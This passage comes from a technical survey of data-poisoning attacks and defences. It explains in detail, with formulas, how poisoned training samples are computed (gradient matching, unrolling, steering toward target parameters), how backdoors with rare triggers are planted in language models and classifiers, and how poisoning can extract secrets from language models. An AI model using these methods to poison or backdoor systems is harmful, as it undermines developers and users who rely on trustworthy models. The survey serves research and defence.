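Full knowledge is also the natural assumption for a guarantee, because a limit on the harm a fully informed attacker can do with a given budget also holds for any less informed attacker with the same budget. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the most informed attacker possible, one who knows even the parameters at every step of training, so its certificates also cover an attacker who changes plans during training. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) acknowledges that white-box assumptions "exaggerate the capabilities of a real-world attacker" but uses them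 to test its defence.

The main objection is that these assumptions can misrepresent the actual risk. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) points out that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, and that security companies often mix public features with undisclosed ones. It also argues that existing definitions of attackers are too rigid to describe such systems. A developer who tests only against an all-knowing attacker can't tell whether hiding some features would help, and may work on something less useful instead.

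Both sides have a point. Someone who wants a guarantee should assume the attacker has full knowledge, while someone who wants to estimate the risk to a particular system should ask what its likely attackers could find out. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) similarly argues that secrecy in general is acceptable as one measure among many but dangerous as the main protection.

### Taking knowledge away

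Suciu and colleagues measured how much each kind of knowledge matters. Their framework, FAIL, has four dimensions: the attacker's knowledge of the features, of the algorithm, and of the training instances, and the attacker's "leverage", the set of features it can change. Leverage is a form of access, but it belongs in the comparison because a learner can limit it instead of keeping information secret.

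They tested StingRay, their own targeted clean-label attack. It starts with samples that resemble the target and whose correct label is the one the attacker wants the target to get. It changes some of their features to match the target's, and repeats this until a model trained by the attacker misclassifies the target. One experiment ran 1,717 attacks on a linear classifier that detects Android malware using 545,333 features. Each attack used at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Another experiment attacked a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 targets and at most 64 poisoned images for each. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the learner's model.

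| Attacker's limitation | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Knows only some features | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| Uses a different algorithm or settings | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Has only part of the training data | 27% | 68% |
| Can change only some features | 32% | 70–78% |

Hiding features protected the malware detector most. Based on the surrogate, an attacker who knew 20% of the features expected 79% of the attacks to succeed, but only 3% did. Hiding the training data was less effective, since attackers who had none of the original samples and trained on a smaller set from the same source still succeeded 21% of the time.

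None of these secrets made much difference for the image classifier. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so an attacker who sees the middle of each picture can guess what the network has learned from the parts they can't see. An app's permissions and network addresses are harder to infer from one another. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change raised the success rate slightly. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the restriction reduced the overall change to each image and made the attack more precise.

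Limiting leverage worked much better in two other systems. One predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the databases, and succeeded only 6% of the time even with full knowledge. The other system predicts data breaches at companies. An attacker with broad influence over its features succeeded 63% of the time, while one with less influence succeeded 5% of the time. Limiting leverage also passes Kerckhoffs's test, since it still works when the attacker knows about it.

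### Choosing a surrogate

Muñoz-González and colleagues showed that poison can transfer between learning algorithms, and Demontis and colleagues later studied when it does. They considered step-by-step availability attacks like those Biggio and colleagues used on handwritten digits.

Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on clean data with respect to the poisoned sample, meaning the direction in which a small change to the sample raises the loss fastest. An attacker with full knowledge moves the sample a short distance s along g and raises the loss by about s‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. An attacker with a surrogate can only compute the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. Moving the same distance along ĝ raises the learner's loss by about s⟨ĝ, g⟩/‖ĝ‖. The ratio of the two is

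⟨ĝ, g⟩ / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the surrogate attack achieves half as much with each small step, and at 90 degrees it achieves nothing.

The experiments used classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The learner had 500 training images, and the attacker added up to 125 (ε = 0.25), or 20% of the combined set. Demontis and colleagues averaged the results over ten random draws of the data. They trained each kind of classifier with strong and with weak regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that makes the model simpler and smoother.

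For evasion, strongly regularised surrogates were generally best, whatever the target. Their loss changes smoothly from one input to the next, so the attacker is less likely to find a weakness that exists only in the surrogate. For poisoning, resemblance to the learner's model mattered more, and the best surrogates usually had a similar level of regularisation to that model, though some strongly regularised surrogates transferred well to linear classifiers in general. A smaller experiment on photographs of faces gave mostly similar results.

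An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how strongly the learner regularises, and may be able to estimate it, so keeping this setting secret is unlikely to protect the learner for long. Stronger regularisation made classifiers of the same type less vulnerable to poisoning, so it gives some protection itself.

Poison designed against a surrogate sometimes did more harm than poison designed with full knowledge. The search for a good poisoned sample can get stuck at a point that no small change improves, and a smoother surrogate can help it get past such points. A white-box experiment therefore measures the strongest attack the researchers found, and only a proof can rule out a stronger one.

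These results are from 2018 and cover small classifiers. At the time, nobody had an efficient availability attack designed directly against neural networks, and attacks designed against simple linear surrogates did little harm to these networks.

### One sample and a few facts

Until recently, theory suggested that an attacker needed either a lot of poison or a lot of knowledge. Suppose an attacker wants to add one false reading to 100 clean sensor readings and make the mean exactly 50. The attacker must know the sum of the clean readings to choose the false one. If the sum is 1,000, the false reading must be 4,050. A 2024 proof by Lê-Nguyên Hoang applies the same idea to linear models. The attacker chooses target parameters, adds up the pull of every clean sample on them, and designs one sample that cancels the total. This requires knowing the entire training set. Proofs for attackers who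 knew less required many poisoned samples, sometimes a fixed share of the data.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one sample can be enough without knowledge of any individual clean sample. Their attacker knows only:

- R, a limit on the length of any clean input (treating the input as a vector)
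- n, the number of clean samples
- the learning algorithm and the strength of regularisation
- the type of model, and a limit B on the size of its outputs

For a linear classifier, the argument is short. The learner picks the θ that minimises

½‖θ‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)

where C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty on large parameters. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one sample x_p of length r in that direction, with label +1. When inputs have many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given sample. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between x_p and every clean sample is therefore smaller in size than some small number τ.

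Suppose training ended with ⟨θ, x_p⟩ below 1, so that the poisoned sample still had a loss. At the minimum, θ is C times the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the samples that still have a loss. The poisoned sample contributes Cr² to ⟨θ, x_p⟩, and each clean sample can subtract at most CτRr. So

⟨θ, x_p⟩ ≥ Cr² − CnτRr

If r is large enough, the right-hand side is greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption. So ⟨θ, x_p⟩ must be at least 1 when training ends. At test time, the attacker adds B times x_p to an input x. The score of x alone is at least −B and the addition contributes at least B, so the total is at least zero and the classifier outputs +1.

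The required length can be so large that even a crude filter would catch the sample. For example, with 1,000 clean samples of 1,600 features each, and R and C both equal to 1, there is about a 94% chance that every cosine is below 0.1 in absolute value. The bound then requires an r of just over 100, which makes the sample 100 times longer than any clean one.

The attack is much harder to notice if the clean data have no component in some direction, such as a pixel that is black in every image. An attacker who knows of such a direction needs only r > 1/√C, or just over 1 in this example. The poisoned linear model then gives the same outputs as the clean model on all clean inputs, so no test on clean data could reveal the backdoor.

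Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to linear regression, where the attacker also needs to query the trained model, and to ReLU networks, which are neural networks that set negative intermediate values to zero. The result for networks further assumes that the attacker knows an upper bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned sample. The network must have very wide layers and no constant terms, its weights must stay close to their random starting values, and it must still have the poisoned sample memorized when training ends.

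Peinemann and colleagues also ran the attack on seven standard datasets, with between 1,000 and 50,000 training samples. One poisoned sample was enough to make the model give the attacker's chosen label to every test input with the trigger, and accuracy on clean data fell only slightly, if at all. The poisoned sample could be much shorter than the proof requires. On three datasets, including CIFAR-10, it was no longer than the longest clean sample, although on CIFAR-10 the trigger was about four times that length. They did not study whether filters would catch the poisoned sample.

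### Backdoors in language models

An attacker needs even less knowledge to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The attacker writes text in which a rare phrase comes before the unwanted behaviour. Any model trained to predict the next token, whatever its size or architecture, can lower its loss by learning this connection. As Cinà and colleagues note, an attack with a fixed trigger does not have to optimise its poisoned samples, so the attacker needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

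The only thing the attacker needs to know about the clean data is that the trigger almost never occurs in them. A rare phrase plays much the same role as an unused pixel in a linear classifier.

More complicated attacks can transfer just as widely. The attack by Draganov and colleagues, which gives a model a hidden preference, worked regardless of which model produced the poisoned data and which was trained on it. In image classification, too, some backdoor research assumes the attacker knows very little. The attacker in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) can change part of the training set but has no access to the network's architecture, its training procedure or the finished model.

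Keeping the model secret is therefore a poor defence against backdoors. It may be more useful to hide how the learner collects and cleans its data, because the attacker then has to guess how many poisoned documents will survive. The effect that Clarke and colleagues found would also be hard to exploit without knowing what data the learner has, since it depends on some of the clean data closely resembling the poison.

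### What the learner knows

The learner has the large advantage of knowing its own model and training procedure completely. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) describes the poisoning rate as the only thing a defender may not know. This is too optimistic in general, since a learner may also have no trusted samples and no idea of what the attacker wants, and different defences depend on each of these.

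Some defences need to know ε, the proportion of poisoned samples. *De-Pois* (2021) criticises TRIM, a defence for regression, for assuming that the learner knows this proportion, which the attacker controls. With the sensor readings, a learner that discards the three highest of the 103 removes all three false ones. If it discards only one, two false readings of 1,000 remain and the mean is about 29.4. If it discards ten, it also loses the seven highest clean readings, which lowers the mean a little. Overestimating ε usually does less harm than underestimating it when the clean data are well behaved, but it can remove rare samples that the model needs. In practice a learner may only be able to set an upper limit on ε, for example from the share of its data that comes from strangers.

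Other defences need trusted samples. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests how each suspicious sample changes the model's accuracy and removes those that do the most harm. According to Suciu and colleagues, it needs a sizable clean set for these tests. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) also lists methods that use a small trusted dataset to guide training. Trusted samples take effort to obtain because someone has to check them or collect them from a reliable source. If the attacker has poisoned them too, the defence measures harm against poisoned data.

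RONI also assumes that the attacker wants to reduce accuracy in general, so it looks for samples that do this. But a targeted attack may change one prediction and leave the rest alone. Suciu and colleagues ran a version of RONI that did not need a clean set against 97 successful StingRay attacks on the malware detector, and it found none of the poisoned samples. They then wrote a variant that is given the input the model got wrong and looks for the samples responsible. This corrected 15% of the malware attacks. It corrected 40% of those on the vulnerability predictor, but reduced the model's performance by about a third. A learner can use this variant only after discovering the mistake, and by then the attacker may already have achieved their goal.

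Knowing when each sample arrived can also help the defender. One older defence trains small models on data from separate periods and has them vote on which samples are suspicious, assuming that an attack will affect only a few periods. It corrected 55% of the attacks on the data-breach predictor, but it could not run on the photographs because they had no reliable dates.

A learner with none of this information must make an assumption about how clean or poisoned data look. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* weights each sample by its position relative to its nearest neighbours, assuming that this differs between poisoned and clean samples. According to *De-Pois*, another defence, Sever, relies on the assumption that the gradients of the training samples do not vary too much in any direction. An adaptive attacker who knows the learner's assumption can search for poison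 that looks clean under it.

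## What the attacker wants, and how poisoned samples are computed

To search for effective poisoned samples, an attacker needs a way to score each candidate. The score depends on the poisoned model's parameters θ̂, and each goal has its own scoring formula.

### Goals as formulas

L(θ; D) is the average loss of a model with parameters θ on a dataset D, and V is a set of clean samples that the attacker sets aside to check the result.

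| Goal | What the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| Availability | L(θ̂; V) |
| Targeted | −ℓ(θ̂; x_t, y_a) |
| Subpopulation | L(θ̂; V_g) |
| Backdoor | −L(θ̂; V_b) − λL(θ̂; V) |
| Privacy | the probability that the model gives to a secret s after a context c |

In a targeted attack, x_t is the chosen input and y_a is the label the attacker wants it to get. V_g is the set of samples in V that belong to a certain group. V_b is a copy of V in which the attacker has added the trigger to every input and changed every label to the desired one. λ is the weight the attacker gives to accuracy on ordinary inputs. Targeted, subpopulation and privacy attackers usually care about this accuracy too, because a model that works badly attracts attention, and their formulas can include the same term.

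*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack on a group. According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), it lies between availability and targeted attacks, because the attacker targets a kind of input rather than specific known inputs. The attack needs no trigger, so ordinary members of the group set it off without further action by the attacker. Some groups are much easier to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that susceptibility varied widely among groups in one census dataset, even under the strongest attacks available.

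An attacker can also choose which mistake the model makes. Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted a classifier of handwritten digits to read 8s as 3s. They relabelled the 8s in V as 3s and searched for poison that made the loss on these false labels small. When less than 4% of the training data was poisoned, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the error on other digits hardly changed.

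### Where the attacker and the learner agree

L(θ̂; V) estimates the loss on fresh clean samples, which the learner wants to minimise. Of the attacker's goals in the table, only availability is the exact opposite of the learner's goal.

The backdoor attacker's formula, for example, contains −λL(θ̂; V), which is λ times the learner's objective. Given two poisoned models with equally reliable backdoors, the attacker and the learner would both choose the more accurate one. A learner who tests the model's accuracy on clean data is therefore measuring something the attacker also wants to be high.

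The attacker's goal also affects how useful a guarantee is. Suppose a learner can prove that no attack within some budget, whatever its goal, raises the test error by more than one percentage point. Changing one prediction in 10,000 raises the error by only 0.01 points, and misclassifying every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs raises it by at most one point. Both attacks could succeed completely without violating the guarantee.

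### A problem inside a problem

Writing A for whichever formula applies and D_p for the poisoned samples, the attacker's problem is

maximise A(θ̂) over D_p, where θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Computing poisoned samples is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's best response.

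Poisoned samples are hard to compute because they affect A only through training. If the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes a pixel in a poisoned image, the model's loss on V stays the same, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to choose a better pixel value. The attacker could retrain after each change, but a 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and trying a small change to each would take 784 training runs for a single step.

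Some availability attacks, such as min-max attacks on linear models, look for samples that raise the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. The attacker and the learner then optimize the same function in opposite directions, which makes the problem much easier to solve. However, a sample can raise this loss simply by being hard to fit, without changing any prediction on clean data. When Lu and colleagues tried this approach on a small neural network that classifies digits, the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

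### One poisoned sample and one parameter

A model with one parameter shows how the attacker can get a useful gradient without retraining for every possible change. Let the model predict y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)². Suppose 100 clean samples all lie on the line y = x, with Σxᵢ² = 100, so training on them gives θ = 1. The attacker adds one sample with label −10 and can choose its input u.

Training minimises the total loss

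F(θ, u) = ½Σ(θxᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½(θu + 10)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to θ is zero:

100θ̂ − 100 + u(θ̂u + 10) = 0

This equation holds for every u, because the learner always trains to the minimum. The attacker can therefore differentiate both sides with respect to u, treating θ̂ as a function of u, and solve for the rate at which θ̂ changes:

dθ̂/du = −(2θ̂u + 10) / (100 + u²)

If the samples in V also lie on y = x and have an average x² of 1, the attacker's score is A = ½(θ̂ − 1)². By the chain rule,

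dA/du = (θ̂ − 1) × dθ̂/du

At u = 10, for instance, the poisoned model has θ̂ = 0. The rate dθ̂/du is −10/200 = −0.05 and dA/du is +0.05, so the attacker should increase u. The attacker stops at u ≈ 24.1, where θ̂ is about −0.21 and the loss on V is about 0.73. A larger u would do less harm, because a very large u pulls θ̂ towards −10/u, which is close to zero.

The sample an attacker finds depends on the starting point. An attacker who starts at u = −1 and follows the gradient stops at u ≈ −4.1, where the loss is only 0.02. No small change to u increases the loss there, although a much better sample exists elsewhere. In practice the attacker also has to keep u within a plausible range, usually by moving it back to the nearest allowed value after each step.

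### Gradient ascent through the optimality conditions

The same argument works with many parameters. Setting the gradient of the training loss to zero gives what mathematicians call the optimality conditions, or Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and differentiating them gives

∇ᵤA = −(∇ᵤ∇_θF)(∇²_θF)⁻¹∇_θA

In the example, ∇ᵤ∇_θF is 2θ̂u + 10 and ∇²_θF is 100 + u². With p parameters, ∇²_θF is a p × p matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction.

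Biggio and colleagues used this method on support vector machines. Because of the hinge loss, the gradient formula is valid only while no training sample moves onto or off the margin, so they took small steps of fixed size and updated the trained model after each one. If the poisoned sample moves past the margin to the side that fits its label, it stops affecting the model and the search stops. Starting with a copy of an image from the other class, with its label flipped, makes this less likely. As the search went on, the images became blends of the two digits. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened.

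Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, generalized this by stating the attack as a bilevel problem and solving it through the optimality conditions for support vector machines, linear regression and logistic regression (a linear classifier with a smooth loss).

Neural networks are harder to attack this way. For a network with 450,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, the matrix has about 200 billion entries. Attackers can use an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with a vector, so they don't have to store the matrix itself. But the derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum, and developers normally stop training a network before that.

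### Unrolling training

Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped this assumption. Gradient descent is a chain of T steps, each of which computes new parameters from the old ones and the data:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇_θL(θₜ; D_c ∪ D_p)

where η is the step size. Since every step is an explicit formula, the attacker can differentiate through the whole chain, working backwards from the final loss on V to the poisoned sample. Researchers call this unrolling. Doing it naively means storing the parameters after every step, which takes too much memory for a large model, so the attack recomputes them by running gradient descent in reverse. Between 60 and 200 steps were enough in most of the experiments.

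On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, 15% poison raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and a small neural network's to as much as 25%. A larger, convolutional network (the usual kind for images) was much harder to poison. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 barely changed its error in distinguishing three digits, while the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Ten random label flips raised the linear classifier's error only to 2.1%.

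### Gradient matching

Unrolling a long training run on a large dataset takes a lot of compute. In *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), the attacker avoids this by requiring only that each training step move the model toward the attacker's goal. The attack is targeted and clean-label. For example, it might make a network classify one particular photograph of an otter as a dog by slightly altering some photographs of dogs.

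If the attacker could add the otter photograph with the label "dog", training would lower the loss on that pair, and the network would learn the mistake. A human checking the labels would notice, however. The attacker instead alters the dog photographs so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled otter. Let g_a be the gradient of ℓ(θ; x_t, y_a) with respect to the parameters, and g_p the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

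1 − ⟨g_a, g_p⟩ / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction.

This works because a training step of size η with gradient g changes the loss on the otter by about −η⟨g_a, g⟩. As long as the gradient of the whole training set has a positive inner product with g_a, each sufficiently small step makes the mistake more likely. Geiping and colleagues proved a version of this, but their proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned during training. The attacker aligns them only at the parameters of a model already trained on clean data. In the training run they examined, the alignment stayed positive throughout with poisoned data and was negative with clean data.

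To compute the poison, the attacker:

1. picks some training images that already have the label y_a
2. adds small random changes to them
3. adjusts the changes over 250 steps to align the gradients, and after each step cuts them back to the allowed size
4. repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the best result

During the search, the attacker also shifts, crops and flips the images at random, because learners commonly do this in training (data augmentation). Against a learner who used augmentation, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with this step and 32.5% without it. The tests used ten targets on CIFAR-10, with eight newly trained networks for each.

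Gradient matching needs roughly as much computation as one pass through the training data, plus a trained network to start from. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that unrolled a few training steps for 24 networks at once, needed as much as 8,893 passes. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, while their attack took less than four hours. Altering 0.05% of the images, with no pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255, made the trained model mislabel the target 80% of the time. They also attacked Google's commercial Cloud AutoML service without knowing what model it used. The attacker's label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five answers in all of them.

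### Steering toward chosen parameters

An attacker can also first find parameters θ* that meet the attacker's goal, then choose poisoned samples that lead training to θ*. The second step is the same whatever the goal. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, credit Mei and Zhu with first using a target model in this way. A common way to find θ* is to train a model on data with many false labels, more than the attacker could get into the real training set.

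The attack by Suya and colleagues adds one sample at a time:

1. Train a model θₜ on the clean data and the poison chosen so far.
2. Find the sample (x, y) for which ℓ(θₜ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y) is largest.
3. Add it to the poison and repeat.

The attacker chooses each new sample to favour the target model over the current one as strongly as possible. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, and with suitable regularisation, the trained model provably gets ever closer to the target as the number of samples grows. Targets with a low loss on the clean data are easier to reach.

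A short argument gives the minimum number of samples. Leave regularisation aside, and write S(θ) for the total loss of θ on the clean data. If training on the combined data produces θ*, then no other model θ can have a lower total loss on those data:

S(θ*) − S(θ) ≤ Σ [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y)], summed over the poisoned samples

If no single sample can contribute more than m to the right-hand side, the attacker needs at least (S(θ*) − S(θ))/m samples. For example, if the target's total loss on the clean data is 500 higher than the clean model's and m is 2, the attacker needs at least 250 samples.

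Suya and colleagues tested the attack on census data with 15,682 training samples. They picked three groups of low-income people whom the clean model classified perfectly, and tried to make the poisoned model predict high incomes for them. With 1,866 poisoned samples (ε of about 0.12), the accuracy of a support vector machine on the first group fell from 100% to 0.5%. Any attack needs at least 1,667 poisoned samples to produce the same model, so this one was close to optimal for that target model. A different target model might achieve the same goal with fewer samples.

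*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) optimises all the poisoned samples together. It chooses them so that their gradients cancel those of the clean data at θ*:

(1 − q) × (average clean gradient) + q × (average poisoned gradient) ≈ 0

where q = ε/(1 + ε) is the share of poison in the combined set. With a convex loss, a zero gradient means that θ* is a minimum. In a neural network it means only that training would stay at θ* if it got there, and training from a random start may end up somewhere else.

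### How much harm availability attacks do

Poisoning has the largest effects on small linear classifiers. The table compares results from Suya and colleagues on linear support vector machines with those of Lu and colleagues, whose attack is called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA).

| Model and data | Attack | ε | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, dogs or fish | steering | 1.8% | 98.5% | 89.8% |
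| Linear, dogs or fish | steering | 4.9% | 98.5% | 82.0% |
| Linear, digits 1 or 7 | steering | 13.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% |
| Linear, all ten digits | TGDA | 3% | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| Three-layer network, digits | TGDA | 3% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Convolutional network, digits | TGDA | 3% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | TGDA | 3% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TGDA | 3% | 95.0% | 89.4% |

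The data matter as much as the type of model. Thirty-two poisoned samples lowered the accuracy of the classifier for dogs and fish by almost nine points, while 1,737 lowered the accuracy of the one for 1s and 7s by only half as much. This is probably because the dog and fish classifier had only 1,800 training samples, each with 2,048 features, so it could fit a false sample much more easily. Similarly, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, lost more accuracy than the linear classifier for ten digits, and its error roughly doubled.

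TGDA uses matrix-vector products to compute the gradient from the optimality conditions, and alternates one attacker step with 20 training steps. A second neural network generates all the poisoned samples at once by altering real training images without changing their labels. This makes it practical to attack full datasets, on which earlier methods did poorly. The unrolling attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues took 2,153 hours against the convolutional digit network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points, while TGDA took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11. A cruder attack, adding as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

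Lu and colleagues had hoped for accuracy losses much larger than ε, which are possible in simpler settings. For a while it was unclear whether networks are robust to this kind of poisoning or whether nobody had found good enough samples. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) supports the second explanation. Its attack replaces some training images with altered ones, trains a new network from scratch at each step, and computes the gradient through the entire training run. It outperformed the best earlier attack by an order of magnitude and left the network about as accurate as a single-layer network trained on random image features. The modest losses in the table therefore don't show how much damage a better-equipped attacker could do.

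### Testing attacks under the same conditions

Published success rates for targeted and backdoor attacks are hard to compare because researchers tested the attacks on different networks, with different budgets and sometimes on only a few targets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four well-known attacks on image classifiers under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time.

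Feature collision, one of the four attacks, alters a training image so that the network's internal representation of it almost matches that of the target, while the image still looks like its own class. It worked in 92% of trials under the original conditions, but in only 51% when the learner used data augmentation and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for such networks. The success rate of convex polytope, which surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target photograph reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

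They then built a benchmark that uses random targets, runs 100 trials for most tests, and lets any pixel change by at most 8 out of 255. In the fine-tuning tests, the learner trained only the last layer of a network already trained on different images. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Roughly original conditions | Fine-tuning, network known | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
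|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Part of the decline is unsurprising, because feature collision and the polytope attacks need the network's internal representation to stay nearly fixed, which makes training from scratch an unfair test of them. But the same attacks also did badly in fine-tuning when the attacker did not know the network, which is closer to what a real outsider would face. The tests also strictly limit pixel changes, which understates what attackers can do when nobody inspects their data.

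In the benchmark, gradient matching still succeeded in about a quarter of trials when networks were trained from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Geiping and colleagues improved on this result. Poison designed on one type of network worked in only 8% of trials against VGG11, a very different network. When they designed it on six networks of three types, including VGG11, the success rate against VGG11 rose to 35% and the average rate to 41%.

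These results say little about language-model backdoors with a fixed trigger, which need no optimised samples.

### Poisoning to extract private data

An attacker may care more about what a model has memorised than about the model's mistakes. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who wants a secret, such as an identification number, from another person's record in the training data. The attacker knows what such records look like but not the secret, so it cannot compute its own score or check whether a given set of poisoned samples would work.

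The attacker can still influence how the model stores the secret. The poison makes the model assign a high loss to plausible values for the secret. When the learner then trains on the real record, the model can fit it only by memorising the secret as an exception. After training, the attacker prompts the model to complete the record.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested this on nine language models with between 82 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100 secrets in the training data. An attacker who could only contribute data extracted up to 86% of the secrets, compared with at most 15% without poison. The models' scores on standard reasoning tests barely changed, so here too a check of ordinary performance would not have revealed the attack. Beyond a certain amount, adding more poison weakened the attack.

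The natural defence is differentially private training, which limits how much each sample can change the model and adds random noise. It stopped the models from writing out the secrets. But at noise levels low enough to keep the model useful, an attacker who could query the model's loss on chosen text could still pick the right value from a set of candidates. Not every deployed system reveals the loss. Each model was trained for 20 passes over the data, which itself encourages memorisation, so the attack's success rates could be lower for a model that sees each record only once or twice.

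## What it means for a model to stay close to the clean one

Whether a poisoned model counts as close to the clean one depends on what the learner compares. The privacy attack, for example, barely changed the language models' test scores but exposed secrets in their training data.

### Four measures of closeness

The clean model has parameters θ_c, and the poisoned model has parameters θ̂. In the poisoning game of Steinhardt and colleagues, the learner tries to keep R(θ̂), the expected loss on fresh clean samples, low. The damage due to the attack is the excess loss, R(θ̂) − R(θ_c). The table compares this with three other measures.

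| What must be close | Rules out | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on clean data | availability attacks | targeted attacks, backdoors, attacks on small groups, privacy attacks |
| Parameters | for linear models, any attack that uses inputs of limited size | attacks on neural networks that need only a small change in parameters |
| Prediction on each ordinary input | availability, targeted and subpopulation attacks | backdoors whose trigger never occurs in ordinary inputs |
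| Output on every possible input | every attack that works through the model's outputs | nothing, but no test can check it |

The excess loss is an average, so a model can get worse on some inputs and better on others with no net change. If two models each get 5% of inputs wrong, they may agree on every input or disagree on as many as 10%.

For a linear model, a small distance between parameters limits how much the scores can differ. The two models' scores on an input x differ by at most ‖θ̂ − θ_c‖ × ‖x‖. If the distance is 0.01 and no input has a norm above 10, no score can change by more than 0.1. An attacker who can submit an input with a much larger norm can cause a larger change.

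The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because the effect of a small change to some parameters can grow as it passes through the layers. A large distance between parameters also doesn't always mean that two networks behave differently. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but may move the parameters a long way.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that training can reach the same parameters with or without a given sample, so nobody can tell from the parameters alone whether the sample was used. This matters more to an investigator who wants to prove an attack took place than to a learner who only cares what the model does.

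If the model makes the same prediction as the clean one on every input the clean source could produce, not just those in a test set, then no targeted attack has succeeded. Some defences can prove that an individual prediction matches the clean model's, as a later section explains.

Requiring the model to agree with the clean one on every possible input would also rule out backdoors, but that is too strict. Most possible inputs look nothing like the training data, so the data do little to determine a model's output on them. Even two networks trained on clean data will often disagree on these inputs.

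### Equal accuracy with a backdoor

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) define a backdoor as successful if the trigger works and the model performs about as well on clean inputs as it would have without the attack.

A poisoned model can have exactly the same test accuracy as the clean one. Suppose it gives the clean model's answer to every input without the trigger, and the attacker's answer to every input with it. If the trigger appears in a share p of ordinary inputs, the two models' accuracies differ by at most p. A test set of m samples contains no trigger with probability (1 − p)^m. If p is one in a million and m is 10,000, there is a 99% chance that the test set contains no trigger and both models get the same score.

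A bigger test set does not help much. The learner would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and one extra mistake among them would look like any other error.

Real training can produce such models. Peinemann and colleagues proved that it does for linear models when the clean data leave some direction unused. Backdoored language models also often score about as well as clean ones on benchmarks.

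An attacker who runs the training can hide a backdoor even from someone who compares complete models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m. A malicious trainer changes only how this matrix is drawn, and only slightly, so that adding a secret vector z to any input hardly changes the network's output.

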